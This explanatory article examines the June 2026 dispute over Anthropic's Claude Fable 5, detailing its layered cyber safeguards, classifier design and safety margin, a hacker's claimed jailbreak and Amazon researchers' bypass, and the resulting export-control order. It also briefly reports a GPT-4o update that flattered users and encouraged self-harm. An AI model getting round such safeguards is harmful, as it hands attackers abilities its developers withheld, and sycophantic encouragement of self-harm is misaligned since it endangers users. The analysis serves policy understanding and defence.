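# Keeping or withdrawing a dual-use AI model when its safeguard is disputed

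## Dual-use models, their safeguards and the choices open to a developer

A dual-use AI model has abilities that can be used both to protect and to harm. Companies that release such models add safeguards meant to stop people from misusing the dangerous abilities. When a developer learns after release that someone has found a way around a safeguard, it must choose whether to leave the model available, repair it while customers keep using it, narrow access or withdraw it. The choice is harder when the parties disagree about how serious the weakness is, as they did in June 2026 over Claude Fable 5, a model from the US company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model went offline for all users three days after its release, following a government order, and returned on 1 July.

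### Dual use

The usual example of dual use is the search for software vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner never intended, such as hand over data. Code that takes advantage of the flaw is an exploit. Defenders and attackers look for the same vulnerabilities, defenders to patch them and attackers to break in. Much of their work is the same. Both read the code, form a suspicion and test it, often with a "proof of concept", a small demonstration that the flaw is real. The wording of a request may therefore not reveal its purpose. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of 430 tasks built on existing vulnerabilities, covers the analysis, proof-of-concept and exploit phases of this work. Its premise is that the same request for a proof of concept can support either a defensive test or an attack.

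Whether attackers or defenders gain more is still an open question. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examined Project Glasswing, a programme through which Anthropic gave selected large US firms early access to a powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. Access led to more vulnerability disclosures, with no detectable drop in their quality and no slowdown in repairs. Because the firms were selected, the result is weak evidence of what happens when anyone can use such a model. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested AI models on attack and repair in five software environments that had never been public. Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. Repairs were also fragile. After a defender had stopped the first exploit, another succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals, though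 the intervals were not independent of one another.

A developer cannot simply block the whole subject, because the two uses overlap so much. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses include exploit development and penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. Legitimate and criminal work in this category differ only in who does it and with what authority. Low-risk dual uses include finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, and benign uses include debugging and installing patches. For Fable 5, Anthropic said it aimed to block all prohibited and high-risk dual uses, while allowing benign uses and many low-risk dual uses.

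### One model in two forms

A model's weights are the numbers set during training that determine what it can do. A developer can put different safeguards around the same weights and offer the results as separate products. Anthropic did this on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to vetted partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the launch, describes them as two configurations of one model.

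The gap between the two products can be wide. In one of Anthropic's tests, models tried to turn known crashes in Firefox's code into working exploits, without some of the browser's normal defences in place. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, while Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, succeeded in 8.8%. Fable 5 has the same underlying ability as Mythos 5, but when its safeguards detect a cybersecurity request, they pass it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore concluded that Fable 5 gives no uplift over Opus 4.8 on such tasks, where uplift means what a user can do with a model beyond what other available tools already allow. That conclusion depends on the safeguards working. If they failed completely, the public would have access to something close to Mythos 5.

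### The layers of safeguard

Developers combine several imperfect safeguards so that getting past one does not enable serious harm, an approach called defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a safety-trained model combined with input filters, output filters and further monitoring.

The innermost layer is trained refusal. The developer trains the model on examples of requests to decline, then refines its behaviour by rewarding better answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, notes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that this training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying ability intact, so an unusual prompt may still bring it out.

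A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests to the model and the model's answers, and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier works in two stages. First, a "probe", a lightweight detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, and the classifier combines the two results to decide whether to block the conversation.

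Every classifier blocks some harmless requests, called false positives, and lets some harmful ones through, and the developer can choose which mistake is more common. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless, called the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In the company's early figures, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) quoted it as conceding that some of the blocked requests would be benign. An average over all users is a poor measure of the burden on people who work in security, who will trigger the safeguards far more often than someone drafting a letter.

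A developer can also limit access by releasing a model in stages, starting with a small group, or by running a trusted access programme that offers the blocked abilities only to vetted users. Vetting is difficult to do well. The Frontier Model Forum notes that applicants can fabricate credentials, that affiliations change, and that some insiders at legitimate organisations have bad intentions. Strict requirements may also exclude small organisations that would benefit from the model but lack the staff to comply.

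The last layer is monitoring after the fact, which looks for patterns across many requests. It can catch a user who breaks an attack into harmless-looking steps, each of which would pass a classifier. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days for this purpose. Monitoring comes too late to prevent the first misuse, but it allows the developer to close accounts and improve the other layers. It also reduces users' privacy. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that some independent evaluators withheld their test questions from Fable 5 because of the retention rule.

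A company links these layers to its release decisions through a safety framework, a published policy on which abilities call for which safeguards and who approves a release. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. A real attack usually takes several steps, so an attacker with a narrow jailbreak may need a new one for each step, whereas a universal jailbreak can work for all of them. Anthropic also describes a "minor" jailbreak, which gets an answer that the classifier should have blocked, but only to a request within the safety margin, where requests are probably harmless.

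When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was likely impossible. Its goal was to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. If Anthropic is right, reports of new jailbreaks are a normal part of running a powerful model, and a developer needs to know in advance how it can respond.

### The possible responses

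Six responses are open to a developer that hosts its own model, and it can combine several of them.

| Response | How fast it works | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | No change | Possible victims of misuse; ordinary users notice nothing |
| Patch in place | Days to weeks, while the developer retrains and tests a safeguard | Users whose harmless requests resemble the blocked technique |
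| Widen the blocking | Quickly, if an adjustable classifier is already running | People doing legitimate work close to the forbidden area |
| Send risky requests to a weaker model | Quickly, if the routing already exists | Users with flagged requests, who get a weaker answer |
| Restrict to trusted users | At once for those who lose access; slowly for newcomers awaiting vetting | The general public and organisations that cannot pass the vetting |
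| Withdraw | At once | Every customer, including those who never use the risky ability |

Doing nothing is defensible when a jailbreak yields only what other tools already provide. But if the developer has misjudged that, the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision.

A developer can patch a classifier quickly because it is separate from the model and can be replaced without retraining the model. On 30 June 2026, 18 days after Fable 5 went offline, Anthropic announced a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so a patch can also widen the blocking.

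A developer can block requests broadly at launch and relax the blocking later. Fable 5 launched with safeguards that sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, because Anthropic preferred to release the model early with overly broad safeguards rather than later with precise ones. Anthropic's product page for a successor model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists a later update to Fable 5's biology safeguards that substantially reduced false positives.

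Rerouting is less disruptive than refusal, but its effect depends on how a customer reaches the model. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes automatically to the weaker model, and the user is notified. Businesses that connect their software to the model through a programming interface (an API) get this fallback only if they switch it on. Otherwise, Anthropic blocks the request and returns a reason, and the customer's software has to handle the blocked request. Rerouting also makes a model harder for outsiders to assess. Several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8.

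A developer can restrict a group's access to a model only if it can tell which users belong to that group. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 restricted access by foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Withdrawing a hosted model is the surest way to stop further misuse, but defenders lose access to it too. If access leads firms to disclose more vulnerabilities, as the Glasswing study found, withdrawal will leave some flaws undiscovered for longer.

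### Hosted models and downloadable weights

All of these responses except doing nothing require the developer to host the model, keeping the weights on computers it controls and having customers send requests to them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do after release: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy.

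*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares a hosted OpenAI model with an open-weight one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, its hosted model, and outside evaluation then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download and which was downloaded more than three million times a month. A developer can stop distributing such a model and hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but people who already have the weights can keep using and sharing them.

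Safeguards are weaker on models whose weights can be downloaded. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can easily disable an external classifier, and further training can undo trained refusal. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it. The developer therefore has to decide before release what level of risk is acceptable.

Downloadable models also limit what a developer can achieve by withdrawing a hosted one. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best hosted models were less than a year ahead of the best downloadable ones on prominent benchmarks. If a similar gap holds for dangerous abilities, withdrawing a leading model delays general access to those abilities by months.

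### When a safeguard is disputed

A safeguard is disputed when the parties disagree about whether it failed, how much the failure matters or whether anyone can fix it. These disagreements can occur separately, and each requires different evidence.

When a safeguard includes a safety margin, the parties may disagree about whether it failed. Suppose a jailbreak extracts an answer that the classifier should have blocked, but security staff use that kind of answer every day. The classifier did not work as designed, yet the harm it exists to prevent has not occurred. Anthropic called the behaviour reported in June 2026 "a borderline case" of this sort. It had an interest in that reading because it wanted its product back on sale. Someone who relied on the classifier to block everything it was supposed to block could reasonably call the same event a failure.

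People who disagree about how much a failure matters are usually making different comparisons. A model that finds vulnerabilities gives an attacker a good deal of help compared with having no AI, but it may add almost nothing to what other models on the market already provide. The second comparison gives the marginal risk, which is the risk one model adds to that already posed by other developers' models. Considering marginal risk helps avoid blaming one company for an ability that is available everywhere. However, Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can accumulate over successive releases into a large total, even when each looks acceptable alone.

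Whether a fix is possible depends on what the jailbreak exploits. A developer can often train a classifier to recognise one reported technique, as Anthropic did, but variations on it may still work. Some jailbreaks exploit a fundamental capability of the model and would take a long time to patch. In its draft scheme for rating the severity of jailbreaks, Anthropic treats the lack of a near-term fix as a reason for a higher rating. Even an effective fix may block so much legitimate work that customers regard it as a partial withdrawal of the model.

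## The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic and the Trump administration were already in conflict when Fable 5 came out. In February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company refused a Pentagon contract that allowed their use for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which kept defence contractors from using its models on government contracts. Anthropic challenged the designation in federal court, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

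The two sides had also disagreed about which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations due to receive access, many of them overseas, and that the administration approved it. The company then told officials it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post, as cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked it to.

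On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on vetting new AI models. Under the order, developers could volunteer to let the government examine their most advanced systems for up to a month before release, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Officials told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first test case, according to several sources cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

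### The launch and the first bypass claims

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and said in the launch post that the model's new safeguards were robust enough for general release. Outside researchers in a bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting flaws, had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. However, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic also reported that its classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks, though nobody tried to evade the safeguards in those tests.

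Three days later, each side could rely on part of this message. Anthropic had said in advance that some jailbreaks would succeed, and officials had heard that the public would not get the hacking abilities of Mythos 5.

Anthropic notified the government of the launch several times and officials did not object, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, cites people close to the matter who said that agencies within the Commerce Department, which later issued the order against Fable 5, had tested the model and approved it for launch. It is unclear what that approval meant, since the executive order gave the government no way to stop a release.

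The first public claim of a bypass, which was unrelated to Amazon, came shortly after the launch, when a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that he had "liberated" Fable 5. He published screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what he said were the model's internal instructions. Anthropic rejected the claim in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A spokesperson said that the hacker had bypassed the model's conversational refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models, but not the separate classifiers that guard against the worst risks. The company added that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

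Anthropic conceded that one layer of its safeguards had failed but said this did not matter because another layer had worked. It based this judgement on its own examination of the hacker's examples and of recent usage. Reports attribute the government's order to Amazon's findings, not to this episode.

### Amazon's report

In the same week, Amazon researchers who were stress-testing Fable 5 found a way to prompt it to identify software vulnerabilities, a task its safeguards should have blocked. Amazon reported the finding to Anthropic first.

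Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan how the finding then reached the White House. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos, and Jassy spoke to Bessent that day. He also said he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading developer's models, not only Anthropic's.

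Other accounts suggest the warning was less accidental. Axios reported that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report, and that at least five other unnamed companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. In Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), a source likewise described Jassy as one of several technology leaders who had raised concerns. The Financial Times reported that Jassy's conversation took place on Friday. These accounts are compatible if Amazon made several calls, but they do not establish whether Jassy set out to alert the government.

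It is also unclear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 at the White House's request or on its own initiative. Nolan could not establish this in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), but noted that a source familiar with Amazon's discussions had told Politico that the government asked the company for feedback on the new model. Amazon would not confirm that it had spoken to officials about Anthropic. Its spokesperson said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

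Amazon had several interests in the matter. It had invested about $13 billion in Anthropic, which in return had committed to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services, according to the Miami Herald. Amazon had tested Fable 5 and also distributed it to customers through its cloud. It had used Mythos Preview since April as one of the first partners in Project Glasswing. After the shutdown, Amazon helped Anthropic review the evidence, and the two companies began working on a common scale for jailbreak severity.

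Amazon stood to lose from a shutdown as an investor and distributor, which makes it less likely that Jassy exaggerated the finding to hurt Anthropic. It also had reason to be seen reporting a security risk promptly, because it is a large cloud provider with government customers. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that the company had "snitched". Herrera and Nolan could not determine whether Jassy expected his remarks to lead to export controls.

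### The calls and the directive of 12 June

The matter had reached the president by Friday 12 June. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials decided to cut off access and that Trump approved the decision soon afterwards.

The two sides describe that day's calls differently. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a "national security threat" without further details. By that account, both models were still online when the deadline passed at 2:30 pm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in one call that the bypass was narrow. Bessent told him in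 one call that he was making a bad decision, according to a Politico report relayed by Nolan.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also called Amodei, at Trump's direction. According to a US official's account in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (3 July 2026), Lutnick said that Anthropic needed to resolve the issue fast and that a letter imposing sweeping export controls was on its way.

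The letter arrived at 5:21 pm. It required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. This included foreign nationals inside the United States because the government applies a "deemed export" standard, which treats giving a foreigner access to a controlled technology as exporting it, wherever that person is. Anthropic's foreign employees therefore lost access too. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 pm but kept its older models online.

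That night Amodei called Lutnick back after realising that the letter in effect meant taking the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, Axios reported. Observers had argued in June over whether officials had failed to foresee that an order about foreigners would also cut off Americans, and Lutnick's reply settles that question. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had already argued that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for all users and had used export controls to do it.

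### The negotiations and the return

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same evening, called the order a misunderstanding and objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over one narrow jailbreak. On Saturday David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's version on X. He wrote that the problem was serious but easy to resolve, and that it was up to Anthropic to act next.

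By Sunday senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington. Tom Brown, one of the company's founders, spoke several times that weekend with Lutnick and with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. He later went through the models' behaviour line by line with government specialists. By Tuesday 16 June the talks were deadlocked and the controls were still in place. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan relay, officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible at present. Meanwhile, dozens of researchers and technology workers signed an open letter arguing that the government had taken the best models away from defenders without a real risk to justify it.

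Two days later Politico reported that the sides were working on a deal that would include a joint method for judging when a jailbreak is dangerous. The remaining work was largely technical. According to a US official quoted by Axios, Anthropic set out to prove that it had already resolved the problem and was only fine-tuning its changes. The NSA and the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged those changes inadequate, and Anthropic made more. The heads of the various agencies then approved the result one by one.

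The government let the models return in stages. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a set of trusted US organisations. Restoring that version first makes sense if the main concern was who could use the models. In a letter about the decision, Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the talks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.

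On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose them, according to a letter described by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, and on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds soon afterwards. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for the rest of its domestic and international Glasswing partners.

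### What the two sides agree on

Both sides accept that Amazon's researchers found the bypass, that Amodei played down its seriousness and that Fable 5 was still online when the directive arrived. By the end of June, they also agreed that the safeguard had let through something Anthropic meant to block. Anthropic's position on this point had changed. On 12 June, according to Axios, its representatives told officials that the finding did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. In its 30 June account, Anthropic described the bypass as real but said it reached only into the safety margin.

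### Whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw

According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and he refused to do either. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) also describes Sacks's post as accusing Anthropic of putting sales of its consumer product above safety. Other officials gave similar accounts anonymously. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. An official told Fox Business that Anthropic had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached.

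A source close to Anthropic denied nearly all of this to Fox Business. The source said the first call contained only a demand to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. The source also said that there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

The officials' accounts are not fully consistent. Sacks described a choice between repair and withdrawal, whereas the official who spoke to Axios described hours of trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. The difference matters less if the 90-minute deadline was real, because an instruction to fix the flaw or remove the model in that time would have amounted to an instruction to remove it. Security experts told the Financial Times that a repair would take weeks of research, and Anthropic took 18 days to produce one that the government accepted.

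Anthropic clearly declined to take Fable 5 offline voluntarily, though it could have paused access while it worked on a repair. Its statement that evening defended its existing safeguards and announced no repair, which gives some support to the officials' impression that it saw nothing urgent to fix. But the claim that it refused to repair the flaw at all rests on unnamed officials and on Sacks, who had publicly attacked the company for months. The denial also rests on an unnamed source. A written record of the calls would be better evidence than either account.

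### What evidence Anthropic saw

Anthropic complained in its statement of 12 June that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one potential narrow jailbreak. It had, however, reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed to be the basis of the order.

That complaint is weaker because Amazon had already told Anthropic about the finding. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon did so "promptly" but give no date. If Anthropic had the findings before the government's 1 pm call, it could probably have guessed what the threat was. If they arrived later, it faced a 90-minute deadline over a problem it could not identify. At some point on Friday, Anthropic knew enough to argue to officials that the technique was simple and that other models could do the same.

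Officials may have had evidence they did not share. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it became clear that the issue needed attention. The official did not say whether the tests took place before or after the directive, or what they showed. If they were completed before 5:21 pm, the government had checked Amazon's work before acting on it.

A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the White House also acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group, how it had got in or how the White House had found out. A spokesperson for Anthropic said that officials never raised the subject when discussing the jailbreak and the export controls with the company. If the suspicion did influence the decision, Anthropic had no opportunity to answer it. However, the claim comes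 from a single anonymous source, and Anthropic did not mention it in its later account of the dispute.

### How much the bypass opened up

The two accounts differ most on what Fable 5 did once the researchers had got past its safeguard. Fox Business reported, citing administration officials, that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Sources told Axios only that Amazon had reached "portions" of Mythos that posed a national security threat.

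Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos 5 and involved only routine defensive work. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found in tests that weaker models could do the same.

In its first statement, on 12 June, Anthropic mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and left out the exploit code. Anthropic had meant Fable 5 to block exploit development entirely, but defenders also write demonstration exploits, so the code does not prove that the bypass was dangerous. Still, readers who relied on the first statement would have underestimated what the model did.

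The best-known outside assessment comes from Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security. She previously worked at Microsoft and has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic gave her the report to review, and she concluded that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She also told The Atlantic, in remarks quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic is not paying her, although the company did choose her as a reviewer.

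The Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar said in an interview with Sy and Hudgins for the US broadcaster PBS on 16 June that many cybersecurity experts who had seen the report considered the government's action an overreaction. Fox Business named no outside expert who had seen the evidence and agreed with the officials.

It is less clear what the government's own testers at CAISI concluded. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the original safeguards were that strong, a simple workaround probably didn't unlock everything they protected. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, published on the day the controls ended, and CAISI had rejected the company's first round of changes. The two opinions are compatible if the testers thought the safeguards were strong overall but still wanted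 this particular gap closed.

Based on what is known, Anthropic's description of the Amazon report is more credible than the claim that the bypass opened the full abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic's description is specific, and a qualified outsider who read the report supports it. What the other five companies told the government is still unknown. Anthropic understood that officials had received only one potential jailbreak. If some of those companies had reported a different or broader one, the government would have had evidence beyond the Amazon report.

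### Competing explanations for the order

Officials also disagreed about what had to happen before the models could return. One told the Financial Times that patching the jailbreak could end the standoff. Another told Axios, in a passage quoted by Transformer, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. If the first official was right, the order was a response to a faulty safeguard. The second official's account implies that the government wanted time to prepare for the abilities of Mythos-class models, and that the jailbreak mattered because it suggested the public might already be able to use them. The return fits either explanation, since Fable 5 came back a few weeks later with a new classifier.

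Some observers doubted that the jailbreak was the main cause. The Council on Foreign Relations called the cause of the ban "hotly debated". Some people blamed the access Anthropic had given the South Korean firm, and others saw a continuation of the Pentagon dispute. Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon, but Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth undercut that denial by writing on X that events were proving him right to have thrown Anthropic out of his department. His post shows hostility, but it is not evidence that he influenced the order, which came from the Commerce Department.

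The Washington Post's report about the NSA is more relevant to the question. If the agency was already seeking emergency controls before 9 June, Amazon's finding gave officials an opportunity to take a step that some of them already wanted. In that case, Fable 5 might have gone offline even if Amodei had immediately promised to repair the safeguard.

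## Three views on whether the model should stay available

Whether Fable 5 should have stayed available does not depend on whether officials were hostile to Anthropic or on Anthropic's interest in selling it. Three positions emerged in June 2026. Administration officials held that Anthropic should have repaired the model at once or taken it offline. Anthropic and many security researchers wanted it to stay available during any repair. Several lawyers and policy analysts thought that neither a company nor an official should make such a decision without agreed tests and a set procedure.

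### Fix it or pull it

David Sacks set out the administration's case in his post of 13 June. As Tom's Hardware reported, he described Fable 5's guardrails as the barrier between a consumer model and the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes him as describing the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Laid out in steps, the argument is:

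1. Only the safeguards separate the public from an ability that the developer itself considers too dangerous to release.
2. Somebody has got past one of them, and nobody yet knows how much further the same technique could go.
3. A developer can restore a hosted model later, but nobody can undo a serious attack.
4. While the doubt lasts, it should count against keeping the model available.

The first step of the argument does not depend on trusting the officials. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, points out that Anthropic itself had judged the less guarded Mythos 5 too great a cyber risk for public release. If people can easily get past Fable 5's safeguards, the newsletter argues, the public version could pose a national security risk large enough to justify intervention. Officials also drew on Anthropic's warnings. *Inside What Led the White House to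 Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a Politico article, reports that they had heard Dario Amodei liken the dangers of the technology to a nuclear bomb and were baffled that he would not take the model down over a known weakness.

The AI blogger Zvi, a critic of the order, gave the best defence of the second step. *The Once And Future Fable #3* compares the situation to a bear that leaves its cage and eats two flowers. The escape matters even though the bear hurt nobody. By this reasoning, it hardly matters that Amazon's researchers found only minor flaws. They had worked with publicly known vulnerabilities and others they had planted themselves, so an official reading the report on 12 June had no way to rule out that the same technique would help an attacker find something new and serious.

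Zvi accepts the bear argument in general but rejects it here, because he thinks the safeguard worked as intended. Two weeks later, Anthropic weakened that reply by conceding that the model had done something its classifier should have blocked. People still dispute how serious the failure was.

Officials also say they had more than doubt. A White House official told Politico that they had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). Neither official gave details that an outsider could check. But the argument from doubt requires much less than proof, which is part of its appeal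 to people responsible for national security.

The third step is weaker than it looks because withdrawal also does irreversible harm, though that harm is spread thinly and is harder to see than a successful attack on a bank. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 back on, but a flaw that a defender would have found in June may still be open when an attacker finds it in August. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director whom Zvi quotes, said that security leaders had been warning that they were running out of time to prepare before attackers make full use of frontier AI. Some customers also turned elsewhere. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told The Verge that companies were signing backup contracts with non-US suppliers.

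### Keep it available and repair it

Anthropic claims that every developer's safeguards have some narrow jailbreaks. If so, officials learn very little from the existence of a bypass, and it is more useful to ask what the bypass lets someone do. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic said its layered safeguards had reduced the risks of Fable 5 to about those of models already on the market. It added that nobody had shown it a worrying jailbreak that led to a harmful result. That is weak evidence, because the model had been public for three days and a competent attacker would not have reported a success.

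The evidence on uplift is better. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reproduced the results in Amazon's report. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, could write the one demonstration exploit. Attackers could therefore already get that particular help from other models.

Security researchers also argued that the export controls hurt defenders. Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who read Amazon's report, made this argument in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Defenders find flaws, repair them and test the repairs, and a model that cannot do this work for attackers cannot do it for defenders either. She also expects foreign and downloadable models, which US export controls cannot reach, to match many of Fable 5's and Mythos 5's abilities within months. If that happens, the controls would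 barely slow attackers while still holding back the defenders who obey them.

Moussouris cites as a precedent the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which participating states coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods. In 2013 its members added "intrusion software" to the list, in wording so broad that it also covered disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. Moussouris spent years on the US expert group that negotiated exemptions for defensive work. Both measures hit defenders for doing technically the same things as attackers, but the Wassenaar controls threatened to slow defenders for years, whereas the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days.

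Many of her colleagues agreed. Nearly 80 security executives and experts had signed the open letter to the administration by the time Bracy described it in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the best Chinese downloadable models were only months behind the best American ones. The letter is good evidence of how much professionals value such models, but because most of the signers had not read Amazon's report, it is poor evidence of what the bypass exposed.

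Anthropic and Moussouris agreed that the model should stay available but disagreed about whether to repair its safeguard. Moussouris thought the right response to the report was to leave the safeguard alone. She wrote that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defence. Anthropic's new classifier can block the behaviour, but it produces more false positives in routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris replied that this was exactly the damage she had predicted, because routine coding and debugging are what defenders do all day. She added that few of the organisations most in need of help will ever qualify for access to Mythos.

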